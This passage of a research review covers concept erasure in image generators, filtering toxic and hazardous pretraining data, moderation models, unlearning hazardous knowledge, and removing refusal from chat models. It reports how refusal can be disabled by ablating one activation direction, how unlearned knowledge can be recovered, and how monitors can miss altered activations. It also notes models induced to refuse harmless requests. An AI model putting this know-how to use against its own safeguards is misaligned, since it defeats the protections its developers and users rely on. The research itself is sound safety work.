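3. Have a recognition model choose the best of five labels for each result. For a car, the labels are car, cat, chair, table and teddy bear.
4. Count the share of results that get the anchor's label.

Averaged over all fifteen concepts and two recognition models for each, UCE reached the designer's chosen destination 33.7% of the time, OCE (a method that rotates the model's internal representations) 30.0%, and STAGE, the paper's own method, 54.9%. The two older methods did so not much more often than chance, which is 20%.

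For the five objects, the paper's other scores show that one measure is a poor predictor of another. The forgetting score is 1 if the erased object never appears more often than chance, and the preservation score is 1 if the other four objects are generated as well as before.

| Method | Forgetting | Preservation | Redirect rate (from images) | Redirect rate (from 3D shape) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
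| UCE | 0.57 | 0.65 | 34.0% | 39.3% |
| OCE | 0.83 | 0.41 | 41.3% | 42.0% |
| STAGE | 0.90 | 0.61 | 83.3% | 80.0% |

OCE removed nearly as much as STAGE but reached the anchor about half as often. Dziekan and colleagues give a geometric reason. A rotation keeps all distances the same, so if it moves "cat" onto "chair", it must move "chair" somewhere else. STAGE uses a transformation that can merge the two points. However, when STAGE erased "cat", preservation of the other objects was only 0.22.

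The recognition model must assign one of the five labels even to a shapeless lump, so a low redirect rate doesn't show whether the remaining results are the old concept, another object or nonsense. In the paper's examples for "chair", which use seven random starting points, STAGE produced a teddy bear every time, while the other two methods mostly produced distorted or unrelated objects. Materials were harder for every method. Even STAGE redirected only 33–39% of them, and ceramic was barely affected.

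Words that describe an erased object can also attach to another object in the image. Saha and colleagues erased one object and then asked for it together with a second. With "bench" erased, for example, a request for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The first object's attribute spread to the second in 35% of images from the original model and in 52–61% after erasure.

### Avoiding a concept or losing it

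Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an edited model may stop drawing a concept. In *avoidance*, the edit changes how the prompt guides generation, directing it away from the concept, but the model could still draw it. In *destruction*, the prompt still guides generation, but images of the concept have become so unlikely that the model can no longer produce them.

Researchers compared seven methods of erasing a concept, using ten objects and three artists' styles. With every method, the erased concept appeared in less than 5% of images made from ordinary prompts. The researchers then searched for unusual inputs that would bring it back. Under the most effective search, the rate for one method, UCE, rose to 71.2%, which suggests that UCE steers the model away from the concept without removing it. The rate for gradient ascent (training in reverse) stayed at 0.6%, but the resulting model drew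 unrelated concepts correctly only 52.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% for UCE. In general, the methods that best resisted the search did the most damage to the model's ability to draw other concepts.

Methods that seemed to destroy a concept also tended to replace it with one nearby alternative. This resembles the retrained classifier that labels most cars as trucks. In both cases, the input still points toward the missing concept, and the model produces the closest thing it can. Two versions of a method that seemed to avoid the concept gave more varied pictures, much like those the model generates without a prompt.

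But a consistent replacement doesn't prove that the concept was destroyed. Lu and colleagues note that avoidance can also produce one, and an edit that steers every springer to a Clumber spaniel presumably would.

The two categories are also hard to separate in practice. One method first trains the model to draw more of a concept and then applies the opposite change to the weights. The search succeeded against this model only 6.2% of the time. But the same model recognisably filled in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, so a low rate on one test is not enough to show that a model can no longer produce a concept.

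### What a safe anchor secures

A good anchor can be effective for unsafe prompts. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of the model's activations during image generation with activations recorded from harmless prompts. On 4,703 prompts that often lead to inappropriate images, a detector found 665 exposed body parts in the original model's images and 6 after the edit. Image quality on ordinary prompts stayed about the same.

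This count covers only nudity, but some of the prompts are violent or racist, and the pictures they produce can pass the nudity detector and still be harmful. An anchor replaces one part of a scene, so if a designer redirects "gun" to "banana", a prompt for a man threatening a child with a gun may still produce a frightening picture.

Choosing a close relative as the anchor works well for dogs but is also less comfortable for unsafe concepts, because their closest relatives may themselves be borderline. For "nudity", Bui and colleagues' search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy" as anchors. The edited model showed far fewer of the most sensitive body parts but kept more bare feet than rival methods, which the researchers count as an advantage. Someone has to decide what should be removed and what should be kept, because a measure of preservation can't determine that.

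Many of these edits leave the text encoder unchanged, so a monitor that checks the prompt or the encoder's output could still flag an unsafe request. But a perfect edit would make the layers after the edited ones process that request exactly as they process a harmless one.

With an image generator, that is the goal, because the anchor also replaces the content of the request, so the user gets something other than what they asked for. Designers can do something similar with a language model by steering prompts about an unlearned subject to a chosen reply. But a chat model that merely stops refusing has no anchor, so if it then treats a harmful request as harmless, nothing replaces what the user asked for.

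## Removing toxic text from training data

A simple probe of an image classifier's activations can still pick out images of a class the classifier has lost, even if the classifier never trained on any. Researchers have run a similar test on language models, using toxic text such as insults, threats and slurs. Developers often filter such text out of the data for *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text from the web and books, so that the model will write less of it. But a model that has seen few insults may also be worse at recognising them.

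### Writing toxic text and recognising it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each. The training data came from C4, which is text from the web, and the Pile, which adds books, research papers, code and other sources. Perspective, an automatic tool, scored each document from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic, and the researchers removed every document above a threshold. They also tried filtering with a list of bad words, and an inverse filter that removes the *least* toxic documents.

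They measured generation by having each model continue a set of prompts and scoring the results with Perspective. They measured identification by training each model a little further on labelled examples of offensive and hateful text, then testing how well it distinguished new toxic examples from harmless ones. The table gives the average percentage change from the unfiltered model.

| Filter | C4 kept | Identification | Generation | Pile kept | Identification | Generation |
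|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92.2% | +1.4 | +15.6 | – | – | – |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | 99.1% | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 | 97.4% | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 | 90.8% | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | 80.7% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 | 60.1% | −2.7 | −31.1 |
| Bad-word list | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 | 70.7% | −1.6 | −28.0 |

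The strictest filter on C4 halved toxic generation but reduced the model's ability to identify toxic text by about 5%. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a set of hateful messages that people wrote to fool classifiers. On its fourth round, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect score is 100, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On Toxigen, a set of more or less subtle statements about minority groups, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

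The smaller changes could be noise, because Longpre and colleagues' two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one test. But identification got slightly worse at every step in both collections, which is hard to attribute to chance.

A second kind of filter suggests that the filtered models did not suffer simply from having less training data. This filter keeps documents that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. At its strictest, it kept only 45.6% of C4, yet toxicity identification rose by 1.8% and toxic generation rose by 9.6%. One possible reason is that books scored high for quality and also contained the most profanity and sexual content. That can't be the full explanation, because removing the documents that scored highest for quality also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%.

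So filtering out toxic text weakened the models' ability to identify it but came far from eliminating that ability. The test was generous, though, because every model received labelled examples before the researchers scored it. The results therefore show how good a detector someone can build from a filtered model, but they are weaker evidence of whether the model would recognize an insult without those examples.

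### Adding toxic text to make a model easier to correct

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They pretrained small Olmo models, with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and trained two models on each mixture. The larger the 4chan share, the better the models detected toxic text.

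A model of this kind has hundreds of attention heads, small components that each pass information between words. For every head, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell from its activations whether a text was toxic, using 8,960 texts that people had labelled. The classifiers' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none. But more heads had very accurate classifiers, which is more useful because those are the heads worth editing later.

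The editing method, *steering*, shifts the activations of the 30 chosen heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The next table compares a model trained without 4chan text with one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. The two middle columns give the toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' responses to two sets of prompts. The last column gives the models' error in predicting ordinary web text, which shows how much steering worsens their predictions.

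| Model | Steering | Toxigen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| No 4chan | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| No 4chan | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

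Before steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. On the Toxigen prompts, weak steering made it less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering, with much lower error. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappears when the models are compared at similar error. The 4chan model had a toxicity score of 14.3 at an error of 2.85, and the clean model scored 13.3 at 2.88. When the share of 4chan data went above 10%, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

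Why would more exposure help at all? Li and colleagues' explanation is that a rare concept has to share its direction with other concepts. They call the largest overlap between one feature's direction and any other's its *entanglement*, and measure it as the absolute cosine of the angle between them. If a network has to fit *N* features into *M* dimensions, and *N* is larger, then at least one pair must overlap by

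√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) *M*))

or more. Their toy network had twelve features and four dimensions, which gives 0.43. In practice the typical entanglement was about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data started out well above that, and came down toward it as the researchers added examples.

By the earlier calculation for overlapping directions, deleting one of two features with an overlap of 0.95 leaves about 10% of the other's squared length. At an overlap of 0.8, it leaves 36%. If a filtered model represents toxicity in almost the same direction as some ordinary concept, strong steering will damage that concept too. This is plausible, but Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy network. The better linear classifiers and the steering results for the Olmo models are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

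### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Toxicity is a way of writing that appears everywhere, while dangerous technical knowledge appears in far fewer documents, so a filter has a better chance of removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their simplest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining collection. In a later phase of training, they used a less aggressive filter that had a classifier check the flagged documents.

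The test used biology questions that experts chose as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the answer options with one another. Their general knowledge showed no visible damage. They also stayed ignorant through far more additional training on the missing subject than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after pretraining. But when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a research abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models used it well.

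These tests measured what the models could answer, not whether they recognised a request as harmful. The models also had no chat training, so they had no refusal habit to test.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, come closer to the question, because they did test refusal. They rated web text for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5, pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections, and gave all of them the same training to refuse harmful requests. Directly afterwards, every model refused nearly everything. Then they trained the models briefly on school mathematics, which is known to wear refusal away, and counted how many harmful requests each one complied with:

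| Pretraining material | Complied |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0, plus unsafe text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such things are harmful | 20.0% |

The model trained on only the safest text complied with harmful requests more often than the one trained on everything, though the gap of five points is not large. Maini and colleagues think the model never learned how to respond to unsafe material because its training data contained none. That may be right, but they measured only its responses, so it could have failed to recognize the harm, or recognized it and had a weaker habit of refusing.

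In their last step, they left unsafe passages in the training text and scattered a special marker through them. The model learned to predict the marker, so the probability it assigned to the marker at any point served as its estimate of how unsafe the text was. They used this estimate to discard risky continuations, which reduced compliance to 8.4%. When they added the marker only after pretraining, compliance was about 30%.

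To reconcile these results with their own, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise facts that only a few documents contain, but fails for general tendencies that need no special knowledge, such as being abusive or going along with a harmful request. If so, filtering would probably remove only part of a model's ability to recognize danger. A model without detailed virology could still know from news and fiction that someone who wants to start an epidemic is dangerous, but it might miss the danger in a technical question that only a virologist would find alarming.

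Many developers now filter the training data and then also train the model for safety. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content before pretraining, then training a separate copy of the model on safety principles and merging what it learned into the final one. Filters can also remove more than their designers intend. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and tested the filters they found. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. Since abuse of those groups is much of what a toxicity detector has to catch, this underrepresentation could itself weaken detection.

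### Dropping a category from a moderation model

A *moderation model* is a separate model that rates a message or an image as safe or unsafe. Many moderation models are given their list of forbidden categories in the prompt. The prompt for Meta's moderation model Llama Guard, reproduced in *DynaGuard* (2025), lists fifteen categories, from violent crimes to policy violations. The model has to write "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, name the categories. An operator can therefore remove a category by editing the list, and the inputs that used to fall under it must then get some other rating.

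In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) tested this with images and nine categories, including violence, nudity and self-harm. They took images that broke one rule and changed the policy to allow that category, which made "safe" the correct rating. They report only a score *S* that combines the share of correct changes with the model's general accuracy *A*. Solving their formula for the share gives *SA* / (2*A* − *S*).

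| Moderation model | Unsafe images flagged | Rated safe once the category is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, larger version | 91% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 82% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 45% | 55% |
| ImageGuard | 83% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 1% | 100% |

Llama Guard's perfect result doesn't show that it responded to the new policy, because it already called nearly every image safe. ImageGuard's two figures add up to 100%, and so do those for OpenAI's tool, which is what we would expect if both kept flagging the same images as before. Only LlavaGuard and GPT-4o clearly responded to the change.

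LlavaGuard usually rates images from a dropped category "safe". About 11% of the images were still rated unsafe, and the score doesn't show which of these kept their old category and which moved to a related one. Some could easily move, since sexual content and nudity are separate categories that often apply to the same picture.

"Safe" here means only that the policy permits the image. In the examples that Helff and colleagues used for training, the explanation still names the category, adds that some people might find the image inappropriate, and concludes that it is safe because the policy makes an exception. LlavaGuard thus learns to recognise the content and change only the verdict. Older filters for sexual images also rate a violent picture as safe, but because they have no category for violence. The rating alone therefore doesn't show whether a model recognised the violence.

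Other moderation models fix the policy during training. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) tells operators who want a different policy to relabel the data and train again. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) offers a compromise, a middle rating of "controversial" that each operator can allow or block. The model still marks the borderline content whichever the operator chooses.

### Leaving the flagging to a separate model

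If a separate model can do the flagging, the main model may not need to be able to recognise toxic or dangerous text. This is practical because a developer who can filter a training collection already has a classifier that recognises the material, and can adapt it to check requests and answers. The results of Longpre and colleagues suggest filtering the data for the model that generates text and building the detector from a model trained on plenty of toxic text.

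But a separate detector can't do everything that recognition in the main model can. Steering needs a clear toxic direction in the activations of the model that writes the text. Li and colleagues also point out that people are often offensive without realising it, and a model that cannot tell an insult from a joke could make the same mistake. A separate detector might catch the offensive text, but it couldn't help the model write something better.

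The arrangement also depends on someone running the detector with the right categories switched on. A company that hosts a model itself can do that, although O'Brien and colleagues expect some attacks to get past any such detector. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the detector. Filtering still limits what the model has learned, but the model itself then has to recognize any harmful request.

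## Unlearning a hazardous subject in a language model

Filtering the training data comes too late for a model already trained on the hazardous material, and many developers build on models that others trained. They can train such a model to refuse questions about the subject, but this leaves the knowledge in place. Or they can try to make the model unlearn the subject, so that a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a refusal) cannot elicit the knowledge. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, give this protection against jailbreaks as a reason for unlearning, but add that current methods may only hide the knowledge.

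Refusal training also gives the model something new to say, which unlearning often doesn't.

Most of the experiments below use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose 1,273 biology questions and 1,987 cybersecurity questions indirectly measure hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A second test, MMLU, covers 57 ordinary subjects and is used to check whether the model retains its other knowledge.

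Yoon and colleagues object that a low WMDP score shows only that an ability is suppressed, because there is no defined set of training examples to delete and no retrained model to compare with. Someone also has to decide where the subject ends. It is unclear, for instance, whether a model that should forget how to make bombs should also lose the relevant chemistry.

### What replaces the answer

A multiple-choice score doesn't show how the model answers open-ended questions. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart. A model unlearned with the RMU method invented a description of the drug. Another, unlearned with negative preference optimization (the gentler variant of gradient ascent), repeated meaningless tokens.

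The original model refused or expressed uncertainty on only 1.85% of the WMDP biology questions, and the RMU model on 1.36%. The RMU model's low rate is therefore not evidence that unlearning removed a habit of refusing. Many of the questions are technical and presumably don't look dangerous.

The output that replaces an unlearned answer can depend on the language of the question. In an example from *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model answered an English question about bacteria with a long run of the letter "n". When asked the same question in Spanish, it produced a fluent story about a woman's surgery. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge survived in Spanish, but the story looks more like an invention because it has nothing to do with the question.

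Some methods choose what replaces the removed knowledge, much as a designer chooses an anchor concept for an image generator. They train the model on text that replaces the real details with plausible, generic ones. Gu and colleagues point out that this relies on specific names and facts that are easy to swap, so it doesn't extend well to a subject as broad as biology.

Multiple-choice tests can also make a broken model look honest. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, models unlearned with gradient ascent and related methods often chose it, but they chose "I like the weather in California" about as often when that was the fifth option instead. When the researchers put the extra option in a random position, the models chose it about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

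### Representation misdirection

RMU is the best-known form of *representation misdirection*, which works on a model's activations instead of its words. It needs a forget set of hazardous text, a retain set of ordinary text, and a random vector *u* of length one. Further training then makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖*h*′(*f*) − *c u*‖² + *α* ‖*h*′(*r*) − *h*(*r*)‖²

Here *h* and *h*′ are the original and edited models' activations at some layer, *f* is a piece of hazardous text and *r* is a piece of ordinary text. The first term pulls the activations for hazardous text toward the point *c u*, where *c* sets the point's distance from the origin. The second term, weighted by *α*, keeps the activations for ordinary text near their original values. The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the text is about the hazardous subject.

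The target vector can be arbitrary, but it has to stay the same throughout training. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, drew a new random vector at every step, and the changes cancelled out. The model still scored 53.1% on WMDP, compared with 54.4% before unlearning and 26.5% with one fixed vector.

They then tested vectors that represent a chosen concept, which need not be related to the subject being unlearned. In one variant, *addition*, training shifts the activations for hazardous text along the concept's direction. In the other, *ablation*, training removes the part of the activations that lies along that direction, but in practice it overshoots, pushing them in the opposite direction.

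Models that unlearned hazardous material by addition along a concept's direction also produced that concept more often. After one model unlearned biology and cybersecurity using a direction for French, the share of its sentence completions containing French rose from 22% to 51%. With a direction for naming capital cities, its accuracy at giving the capital when shown only a country's name rose from 24.6% to 69.0%. In both cases, scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, fell to between 26% and 28%.

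Random vectors usually had much smaller side effects, with some exceptions. In one, a model that had unlearned with a random vector answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93% of positive film reviews.

### Side effects on refusal

Dang and colleagues ran the same experiment with a refusal direction on two chat models, Zephyr and Llama 3. This is the closest test so far of whether unlearning one thing can undo refusal of another. The table shows the percentage of instructions each model refused and its accuracy on WMDP.

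| Model | Unlearning | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | none | 8.6 | 90.3 | 54.4 |
| Zephyr | addition, random vector | 9.6 | – | 26.0 |
| Zephyr | addition, refusal | 37.5 | – | 26.7 |
| Zephyr | ablation, random vector | – | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| Zephyr | ablation, refusal | – | 49.0 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3 | none | 3.8 | 98.1 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3 | addition, random vector | 4.8 | – | 34.0 |
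| Llama 3 | addition, refusal | 100.0 | – | 31.8 |
| Llama 3 | ablation, random vector | – | 98.1 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3 | ablation, refusal | – | 1.9 | 38.4 |

Adding the refusal direction made Llama 3 refuse every harmless instruction in the test, and ablating it made the model refuse almost none of the harmful ones. The forget set consisted of biology papers and pages about computer code, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. Neither was a collection of chat instructions, yet the change affected instructions on all sorts of subjects. Preserving the model's handling of Wikipedia text was evidently not enough to preserve its refusal behavior.

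The random vector is a good control for addition, because it removed about as much hazardous knowledge and barely changed refusal, but a poor one for ablation, where it removed almost no knowledge. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any meaningful one, so removing it changes very little. The ablation control therefore can't show whether a model that had lost its biology knowledge would have kept refusing.

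A more useful test for most developers would be to unlearn with an ordinary random vector and then measure refusal of *harmful* instructions. The table has no result for that combination. The results show that unlearning can remove refusal across many subjects when its target involves the refusal direction, but not whether standard unlearning does so by accident.

It is also unclear what the model did instead of refusing. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so nonsense would count as not refusing. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 55.1% after ablation, so the model kept much of its general ability, but some of its answers may have been incoherent.

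Dang and colleagues found the direction by training a linear classifier to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones, so it could represent harmfulness as easily as refusal. *HARC* measured these as two separate directions. Ablation could therefore have weakened the model's recognition of harmful instructions, its tendency to refuse them, or both.

### Refusal as the intended destination

Some researchers aim for refusal, so that a model says openly that it can't help with the unlearned subject. The simplest way is to train it to answer "I don't know". When Gu and colleagues did this to a model already unlearned with RMU, it declined 63.4% of the biology questions. But when they followed up, it declined both times on only 26.2% of them.

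ReVa uses representation misdirection with a meaningful vector. It extracts the direction associated with declining from 20 questions that the unlearned model had declined, then uses that direction as the target for hazardous text. The model then declined 60.9% of questions the first time and 45.4% both times. When ReVa started from a model unlearned with a different method, the figures were 64.3% and 63.0%.

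Liao and colleagues write out the whole response in advance:

1. For each item in the forget set, a separate reasoning model explains why the item falls within the forbidden subject. It then writes a refusal and suggests a safer topic.
2. The model being unlearned trains on both the explanation and the refusal.
3. At the same time, gradient ascent lowers the probability of the original hazardous text, and ordinary training preserves other material.

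The next table shows the results for biology. A judging model scored answers from 0 to 10. The first column averages its scores for relevance, refusal and helpfulness on hazardous questions. The second averages its scores for readability, specificity and logic on ordinary questions.

| Model | Hazardous questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.0 | 0.0 |
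| RMU | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Explained refusal | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| The same without the explanations | 9.0 | 2.9 |

Training on bare refusals gave the best score on hazardous questions but worsened performance on ordinary ones, because the model learned a fixed pattern and used it too widely. Refusals that include explanations seem to help the model tell which questions fall within the subject, but the explanations have to define the subject narrowly enough. In a separate test, Liao and colleagues widened the forbidden subject from authors' profiles to personal information in general, and the model began refusing questions that merely hinted at something personal.

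The scores are rough. RMU did better than the original model on ordinary questions, which is hard to explain as an effect of unlearning. The same DeepSeek model wrote the explained refusals and judged the answers, which could favour the explained-refusal method.

A model trained this way has to recognise a hazardous question to explain why it won't answer, so an explained refusal is nearly the opposite of benign handling. It also differs from the result of retraining, since a model that had never read virology would have no particular reason to refuse questions about it.

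### Keeping the harmless uses

Much hazardous knowledge has ordinary uses, so removing a whole concept may remove too much. Kale and Harris built a test from 2,583 pairs of texts about 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity, disinformation and encryption. Each pair covers a harmful use and a harmless use of the same concept. They trained models on both halves, applied unlearning to the harmful half, and then asked the models questions about each.

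A judging model scored each model's answers from 0 to 1, for harm on the harmful questions and for usefulness on the harmless ones. *Separation* is usefulness minus harm, so a model that answers everything or nothing scores near zero. SimNPO, in the table, is a simplified form of negative preference optimization.

| Training | Qwen harm | Qwen use | Qwen separation | Llama harm | Llama use | Llama separation |
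|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Both halves | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.13 | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Both, then gradient ascent | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both, then SimNPO | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Both, then RMU | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half only | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
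| Harmless half plus refusals | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent made the models nearly useless for harmless questions too. RMU and SimNPO preserved more of the harmless uses, but they separated harmful from harmless uses at most about half as well as a model that was never trained on the harmful half. Training on refusals did better than any unlearning method, though it had the advantage of examples showing exactly which questions to refuse.

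After RMU, both models had a harm score at least twice that of the original chat model. This is probably partly because RMU did not remove everything the models had learned from the harmful training text. Another possible reason is that the original models refused many of these questions, but training on harmful answers made them stop refusing, and unlearning the answers would not reverse that.

The model affected which concepts stayed separate more than the unlearning method did. Automation was among the best-separated concepts in the small Qwen model under three of the four methods, but among the worst-separated in Llama under all four. A developer therefore can't assume that a concept that stayed usable in one model will stay usable in another.

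The test leaves out purely malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so it covers harms like fraud better than catastrophic ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a model could learn to tell them apart partly by style.

### Whether the subject is gone

An early experiment showed that a language model can easily rebuild a removed concept. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small models to pick out names in text. They disabled the half of each model's neurons (its computing units) that responded most strongly to place names. In one model, the score for finding names of all kinds fell from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 is perfect. After two more rounds of training, it was back at 0.915.

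The concept moved, mostly from the last layers to earlier ones, and tended to settle in neurons that already held a similar concept. One neuron that used to respond to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well. Lo and colleagues caution against overinterpreting this link, because most neurons scored high on similarity. They had also taught the model place names again, so the experiment shows that the model relearned the concept quickly, but not that the concept survived removal.

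Later work looks for knowledge that survives without any such lesson. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) first explain how a model could hold an answer and never give it. A model's last step turns its final activation into a score for every word. If moving the activation along some direction raises all the scores equally, the probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Information held along that direction therefore never reaches the output.

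If the scores rise almost equally, a little gets through. Under simplifying assumptions, the information about the answer that reaches the output is at most

*ε*² Var(*μ*)

where *ε* measures how unequal the effects on the scores are, and *μ* is the activation's average position along the direction for each possible answer. Making *ε* smaller silences the output, but it does nothing to the activation, which earlier layers produce.

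To test real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder at each layer to write out answers from the activations, then tested it on unseen questions. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, a model unlearned with negative preference optimization answered 2004, but a decoder near the last layer produced the correct answer, 2005. The decoders recovered substantial knowledge on three benchmarks, including WMDP. RMU had looked robust when researchers tested it with linear classifiers, but the decoders recovered much more knowledge from RMU models than those classifiers had.

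The paper's own method trains the model to defeat such decoders. After this training, the decoder produced "2 Silicon Valley techies" on the stag party question. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where most of the twelve unlearning methods they tested only suppress a class at the final decision. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes complete forgetting in large language models as an open challenge.

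In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues accept that their methods may only mask knowledge, and several ways of altering the models' weights restored much of it. In one case, biology accuracy rose from 26.8% to 62.8%, almost the original 63.9%.

### When the failure is visible

If unlearning works, the model can't answer a hazardous question properly, so it can't fully handle the question as it would a benign one. The unlearning method affects how obvious the failure is. Gradient ascent tends to produce strings of symbols that any user would notice, while random misdirection can produce a fluent, made-up answer that only someone who knows the subject would catch.

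A monitor inside the model might catch hazardous text more easily, because RMU pulls the activations for all such text toward the same point. The monitor would need the location of that point. A monitor trained to detect harm in the original model could miss these activations, since RMU has moved them.

A model is most likely to treat questions about the unlearned subject as benign where the removal has gaps. It may still answer a rephrased question correctly, and if it never refused such questions, there may be nothing else to stop it. This is a realistic problem for technical questions, which the original model in Gu and colleagues' tests hardly ever refused.

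Harmful requests about *other* subjects are a separate risk. The model retains information about those subjects, so if unlearning also removes refusal, as ablation did in Llama 3, it may give useful answers. The model handles those requests as benign only if it has also stopped detecting that they are harmful.

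## Disabling refusal in a chat model

In Dang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 stopped refusing requests as a side effect of unlearning biology and cybersecurity. Other researchers have removed refusal on purpose to learn how it works. A model without refusal answers requests it used to turn down, but may still represent them as harmful.

### A direction that refusal depends on

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each one they found a single direction in the activations that refusal depended on. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. When asked about the physical benefits of yoga, one Gemma model declined on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous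 and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues checked the responses for phrases typical of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and had a moderation model judge whether the text was harmful. The second check confirmed that the models were writing unsafe text and not just nonsense. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a study of newer models, found that about 17% of the responses from models with refusal removed were neither refusals nor harmful.

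Later tests found that one direction doesn't always account for all of a model's refusals. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the direction reduced one model's refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The model refused no harmless requests before or after. The same direction worked across different kinds of task, which suggests that refusals lost in one subject could disappear in others. The refusal and attack success rates add up to 100%, so the study appears to count every harmful request the model didn't refuse as a successful attack, though some of those responses may have been useless.

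Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that the effect of removing one direction varied widely between models. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo 3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen 2.5, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1. In GPT-OSS, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI, no single direction worked. One candidate turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and another stopped 88% of refusals but only by making the output incoherent.

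Even in OLMo, many components contribute to the refusal direction. The attention head with the largest effect supplied about 12% of the heads' total contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. A single direction can therefore be enough to remove refusal even if refusal doesn't happen in any one part of the model.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

Like Dang and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it too could represent harmfulness as well as refusal. If it did, removing it would also weaken the model's ability to recognize harmful requests.

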